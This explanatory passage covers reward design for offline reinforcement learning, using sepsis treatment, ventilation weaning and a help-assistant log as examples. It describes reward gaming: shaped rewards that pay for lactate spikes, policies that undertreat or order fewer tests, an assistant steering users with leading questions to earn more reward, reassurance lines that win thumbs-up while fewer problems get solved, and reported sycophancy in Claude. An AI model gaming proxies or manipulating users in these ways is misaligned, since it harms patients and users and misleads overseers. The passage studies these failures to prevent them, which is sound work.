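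The SOFA reward shows how easily a sensible-looking formula can go wrong. Each one-point rise in the SOFA score lowers the reward by 0.125. A rise in lactate of x units lowers it by 2 · tanh(x), where tanh is a function that levels off at 1, and a fall raises it by the same formula. A one-unit rise in lactate therefore lowers the reward by 1.52, about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the entire scale. Because tanh levels off, lactate that rises sharply and then returns gradually to its starting level can earn more reward than lactate that never changes. If lactate rises by four units in one step, the total reward falls by 2.0. If it then falls by one unit in each of the next four steps, the total rises by 6.1, ending 4.1 higher than if lactate had stayed constant. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that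 this reward lacks the potential-based form that would leave the best policy unchanged.

Luo and colleagues trained four algorithms under each reward and compared them with simple policies. The table gives self-normalised importance sampling estimates on held-out patients. DQN is ordinary Q-learning with a neural network, and the other three include safeguards for fixed logs.

| Policy | Outcome | SOFA | NEWS2 |
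|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as observed | 61.5 | 9.5 | −4.4 |
| No drugs for anyone | 84.3 | 13.3 | −4.6 |
| Random doses | 86.8 | 16.3 | −3.8 |
| Imitating clinicians | 86.7 | 15.5 | −4.2 |
| DQN | 87.6 | 12.4 | −3.8 |
| CQL | 89.4 | 13.8 | −4.1 |
| IQL | 84.3 | 10.2 | −5.8 |
| BCQ | 84.3 | 13.3 | −4.6 |

The ranking depends on the reward. CQL comes first under the outcome reward, DQN is the best of the four algorithms under NEWS2, and random doses beat all four under SOFA. Luo and colleagues also counted how often each policy came first across nine measures, and the pattern was similar. CQL came first most often under the outcome reward and DQN under NEWS2, while under SOFA, imitating clinicians came first more often than any of the four algorithms.

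Some of this shifting is probably noise. Random doses scored higher than the clinicians under every reward, which Luo and colleagues treat as a sign that the evaluation is unreliable. The repeated estimate of 84.3 matches 100 × 0.99¹⁷, the discounted score of a survivor whose record lasts the full 18 steps. BCQ and giving no drugs have the same estimate under all three rewards, although the SOFA and NEWS2 rewards depend on each patient's own measurements, so almost all the weight probably fell on the same few patients, or even on one. The study shows that a claim about the best algorithm needs a stated reward and a reliable estimator, but it can't show which reward is better for patients.

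Changing the reward also changes the recommended treatment, and researchers can measure this without estimating any policy's value. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) used data from 21,189 intensive-care stays and started with a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. They then added a reward every four hours for any fall in the patient's predicted risk of death. The average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 to 419 millilitres per four hours. The policy also moved closer to the doctors' behaviour, with the share of their decisions rated clearly worse than the policy's own choice falling from 69.9% to 64.0%.

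Agreement with doctors doesn't prove that the new reward is better. Predicted risk can be a misleading reward because a risk model learns how often patients died under the doctors' care. Suppose patients with a certain pattern of low blood pressure usually survive because doctors treat them at once. The model assigns this pattern a low risk, so a policy gets a good reward for reaching it even if it then leaves the patients untreated. Riachi and colleagues raise this objection to a similar reward. They also describe how penalising high SOFA scores can teach a policy to undertreat the sickest patients, because aggressive treatment is associated with high scores in the records and there are few untreated patients for comparison. An algorithm that also chose blood tests might learn to order fewer of them, because an unmeasured infection cannot lower the reward.

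A reward based on mortality is closer to what patients want, but studies define mortality differently. An early study of sepsis counted deaths within 90 days, Luo and colleagues counted deaths in hospital, and *medR* (2026) counts deaths before discharge from intensive care. A patient who goes home and dies on day 60 counts as a death under the first definition and as a survivor under the other two. A mortality reward also gives the same value to a quick recovery and to survival with lasting organ damage.

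Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to capture such differences. They used a language model to rate each stay from the patient's discharge summary, on a scale from 1, for a rapid and possibly preventable death, to 5, for a good recovery. They turned these ratings into preferences between stays and learned a reward from those preferences. They then trained the same algorithm on this reward and on standard ones, using 25,370 stays. The new reward's policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was similar to that for the outcome rewards. These associations come from past records rather than a trial, and the summaries reflect the opinions of the doctors who gave the treatment.

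Researchers have not settled on one reward. Sun and Tang rewarded only survival, while *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SOFA, a severity score, because it suits a sequence of decisions better than a single final outcome does. A reasonable compromise is to use mortality as the reward and add SOFA only as a potential, so that it guides learning without changing the goal.

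### Keeping only admissible rewards

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, ask which rewards lead to policies that a hospital could evaluate from its log and trust enough to try. Their rewards are weighted sums of a few features. For each set of weights w, they train a policy on the log and estimate its expected feature totals μ by per-decision importance sampling. The policy's value is then w · μ, and the value of the clinicians' behaviour is w · μ_b, where μ_b is the clinicians' feature totals.

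A reward is admissible if it meets two conditions. The consistency condition keeps the new policy's value close to the clinicians' value. For positive values and ε below 1, it is:

w · μ_b / (1 + ε) ≤ w · μ ≤ w · μ_b / (1 − ε)

The evaluability condition requires a lower confidence bound that is not too far below the estimate:

lower bound ≥ (1 − Δ) · w · μ

If the clinicians' value is 60 and both thresholds are 0.5, the new policy's value must lie between 40 and 120, and its lower bound must be at least half its estimate. The consistency condition has an upper limit because clinicians are imperfect but reasonable. If a reward leads to behaviour very different from theirs, the designer has more likely forgotten a constraint than found a much better treatment. When a proposed reward fails, an algorithm searches for the closest reward weights that pass.

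The main test concerned when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. Weaning a patient too late raises the risk of infection and oversedation, and weaning too early can mean putting the breathing tube back in (reintubation). The log held 6,883 admissions, and each hour the policy chose whether the patient should be on or off the ventilator. The reward penalized more than 48 hours of ventilation, reintubation, and abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. The table lists the penalty weights in that order.

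| Proposed weights | Effective sample size | Adjusted weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | 2.0 | [0.82, 0.13, 0.05] | 13.3 |
| [0, 1, 0] | 24.6 | [−0.07, 0.82, 0.08] | 32.7 |
| [0, 0, 1] | 113.1 | [0.25, −0.06, 0.68] | 119.1 |
| [0.33, 0.33, 0.33] | 79.9 | [0.16, 0.43, 0.40] | 95.6 |

Penalising only long ventilation led to a policy that could hardly be evaluated from the log, with an effective sample size of 2.0 patient stays. Small weights on the other two penalties raised this to 13.3, which is still far too few to judge whether a policy is safe. The researchers had also shortened the test stays to about 20 hours, and longer stays would usually give smaller effective sample sizes.

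Both thresholds were loose, at 0.9. This allows a positive value to be anywhere from about half the clinicians' value to ten times it. The consistency condition compares only total scores, so two policies that treat patients very differently can both pass if their totals are similar. A person also needs to check the adjusted weights. In the third row, for example, the weight on the reintubation penalty is −0.06, which turns the penalty into a small reward for having to reintubate a patient.

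### Convenience and clinicians' habits

One objection to this method is that it picks rewards because they are easy to evaluate, and so preserves whatever clinicians already do. The ventilation study gives this objection some support. Prasad and colleagues note that clinicians tend to keep patients on ventilators too long, and the admissible rewards favour the same caution by putting most of their weight on abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. If a hospital started the project to shorten ventilation, the method would work against that goal. The log also included only patients who left hospital alive, so it contained no evidence about decisions that ended in death.

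A simpler experiment shows which of the two conditions causes this. An agent moved around a map and received a reward for getting closer to the top-right corner, but the logging policy tended to step left. With a tight threshold, the consistency condition left only the true reward, so it recovered the logging policy's goal rather than its tendency to step left. That tendency affected the evaluability condition more. The bounds were tighter for policies that moved left than for those that moved down, because the log contained many leftward moves and few downward ones.

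The objection is right that how easily a log can evaluate a reward's policy has no bearing on whether the reward is good. But it is wrong about deployment, because a hospital can't responsibly use a policy that matches only two patients' worth of data, however good the reward behind it. An analyst can therefore use admissibility to decide which policies to try now, and keep the original reward on record as the goal. If the original reward fails the evaluability condition, the hospital knows which data to collect next, such as data from cautious early weaning under close supervision. Prasad and colleagues also see reward design as a repeated process, in which each deployment widens the range of behaviour that the next log can evaluate.

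### Treating a written reward as evidence

Both admissibility conditions take the features in the reward as given, but the designer may have left out a feature because it never mattered in the situations they had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as its definition. In the paper's example, a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. Its designer rewards short routes and penalises grass but doesn't think of lava, so the reward isn't reliable evidence of how the robot should treat lava.

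Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings they considered:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β · w · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature totals of a robot that follows the written reward in those settings, and β is the designer's assumed competence. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights. The settings contained no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the weight on lava has no effect on w · φ̃. The written reward is therefore equally consistent with a huge penalty for lava and with no penalty. The robot remains uncertain about how bad lava is, so a cautious planner avoids it.

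Suppose a company's assistant never promised a refund in 1,000 logged conversations, and the company's reward doesn't mention refunds. The company left them out because it never had to think about them, not because it decided that promising refunds is fine. Before training, an analyst can list the features that hardly vary in the log and treat their weights in the reward as unknown.

In simulated maps, robots using this method mostly avoided lava, while robots that took the written reward literally often drove into it. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier's labels for each patch of ground. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. Inference was harder for this method because it had to use a weighted sum of the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned from those labels. The method also makes robots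 cautious about everything new, so they would avoid unexpected things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a related method that combines rewards the designer wrote separately for each environment, treating each as evidence of what the designer wanted. An analyst could do the same for different hospitals or types of question if a single formula might not fit any of them well.

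Past behaviour alone usually can't determine the reward weights. Riachi and colleagues describe a ventilation study that learned seven reward weights from clinicians' decisions. The resulting policy matched the clinicians' ventilation choices 99.6% of the time. A policy with seven equal weights matched them 99.7% of the time, although the two sets of weights were very different.

### Doing acceptably under every candidate

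If several rewards remain plausible, an analyst can look for a policy that does acceptably under all of them, usually by choosing the one whose worst result under any of them is best. This choice depends on how the analyst measures "worst". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that shifting the zero point of the features can change the choice completely, and conclude that rewards need a reference point.

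In the help-assistant log, the candidate rewards are the solved rate, thumbs-up, and the number of later messages, counted negatively so that fewer is better.

| Rule | How often the assistant asks first |
|---|---|
| Make the lowest raw score as high as possible | Never |
| Make the smallest gain over the logging policy as large as possible | 20% of the time |
| Make the largest shortfall from the best score as small as possible, with each reward scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 50% of the time |

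The first rule depends only on the message score, which is always the lowest of the three, at −2 to −5. The second rule leaves the logging policy unchanged, because asking more often reduces thumbs-up ratings and adds messages, while asking less often solves fewer problems. The third rule gives a result between the other two.

Comparing with the logging policy suits cases where a mistake could do serious harm, because the new policy should do no worse than the logging policy under any candidate reward. A similar reference worked best in the robot experiments, namely the average feature totals from the settings the designer had considered. But requiring the new policy to do no worse under every candidate means that one badly written candidate can block all improvement. If the candidates conflict as directly as they do here, the people responsible have to decide themselves which matters more.

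### What defining the reward late protects against

Defining the reward after collection has two advantages. The analyst can first see what followed from the logged actions, including effects nobody predicted. A new policy also cannot influence the choice of reward, because the analyst makes that choice before the policy runs.

In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg (2020) analyse what can happen without that second protection. An agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it may steer the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn, or choose actions that are worse than an available alternative under every candidate reward. They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's behaviour can't change which reward function it should expect to end up with. A stricter property, uninfluenceability, requires the process to learn facts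 about the world that the agent's actions don't alter.

Suppose the help assistant asks each user whether speed or care matters more, and the answer determines its reward. It can earn 8 points if the user says speed and 4 if the user says care. With a neutral question, half the users choose speed, and the assistant averages 6 points. With a leading question, 90% choose speed, and the assistant averages 7.6 points without helping anyone more.

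A fixed log prevents an agent from influencing the analyst's choice between rewards, but it doesn't make every reward safe. If the log contains both neutral and leading questions from an assistant, and the reward depends on what each user said, offline training will favor leading questions because they get higher rewards. The analyst can prevent this by basing the reward on something the assistant can't influence, such as preferences users stated before the conversation.

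The protection also weakens once the company deploys the trained policy and collects a new log from it, because that policy has shaped the conversations the analyst will use to judge the next reward. In the thumbs-up example, suppose the new assistant always adds the reassuring line, and 10 of the 16 thumbs-ups for reassured answers came from solved conversations. At the same rates, the new log will show thumbs-up in 12.5% of solved conversations and 7.5% of unsolved ones, so the proxy will still look sound. The analyst won't be able to tell from this log that the line lowers the solved rate, because it will contain no conversations without the line. Users may also change their habits in response to the new assistant. A company can reduce these problems by keeping a small random share of traffic on the old policy and recording which reward trained each version.

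Seeing the consequences first also makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect, as the previous section explained.

### Checks before and during deployment

The easiest check is to estimate an outcome that played no part in the reward. The importance weights for the new policy already exist, so this takes one more weighted average. In the thumbs-up example, the solved rate is 12.5 points lower with the reassuring line, a difference of 2.8 standard errors, so the analyst could have found evidence against the reward in the same log. The extra outcome should come from a different source than the reward. Side-by-side preferences are a poor check on thumbs-up because both measure what users like at the time. Whether users return with the same problem is a better check.

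Averages can hide a problem that affects only some topics. Anthropic, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reported how often its model Claude was sycophantic when people sought personal guidance. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, which Anthropic described as exceptions.

Experts can find problems that no logged field measures. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) builds repeated review by clinicians into the design of treatment studies. It helps to give experts both a random sample and the episodes that the reward ranks highest, where faults in the reward are most likely to appear. If a fault affects 5% of episodes, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The experts should not be told an episode's policy or score. If a learned reward depends on a model's labels, experts should check those too. Tan and colleagues, for example, had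 three clinicians independently rate 150 of the discharge summaries that the language model had scored. The company also has to decide in advance what it will do if experts object but the numbers look good. OpenAI faced that situation and acted on the numbers.

The last check is a small live trial that randomly assigns users to the old or new policy, because old episodes can't show how people will respond to the new one. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 300 conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the solved rate from 60% to 50%, and about 1,200 per group for a fall in thumbs-up from 5% to 3%. The trial should measure outcomes outside the reward, last long enough for delayed harm to appear, and have a rule for stopping early if things go badly.

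A help assistant can start such a trial after modest checks because a person can correct most of its mistakes, but medicine requires more. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes between systems that suggest hypotheses, systems that advise a clinician and systems that control a device, and argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. A ventilation policy might first run silently alongside clinicians, then offer advice they can reject, and only later act under supervision.
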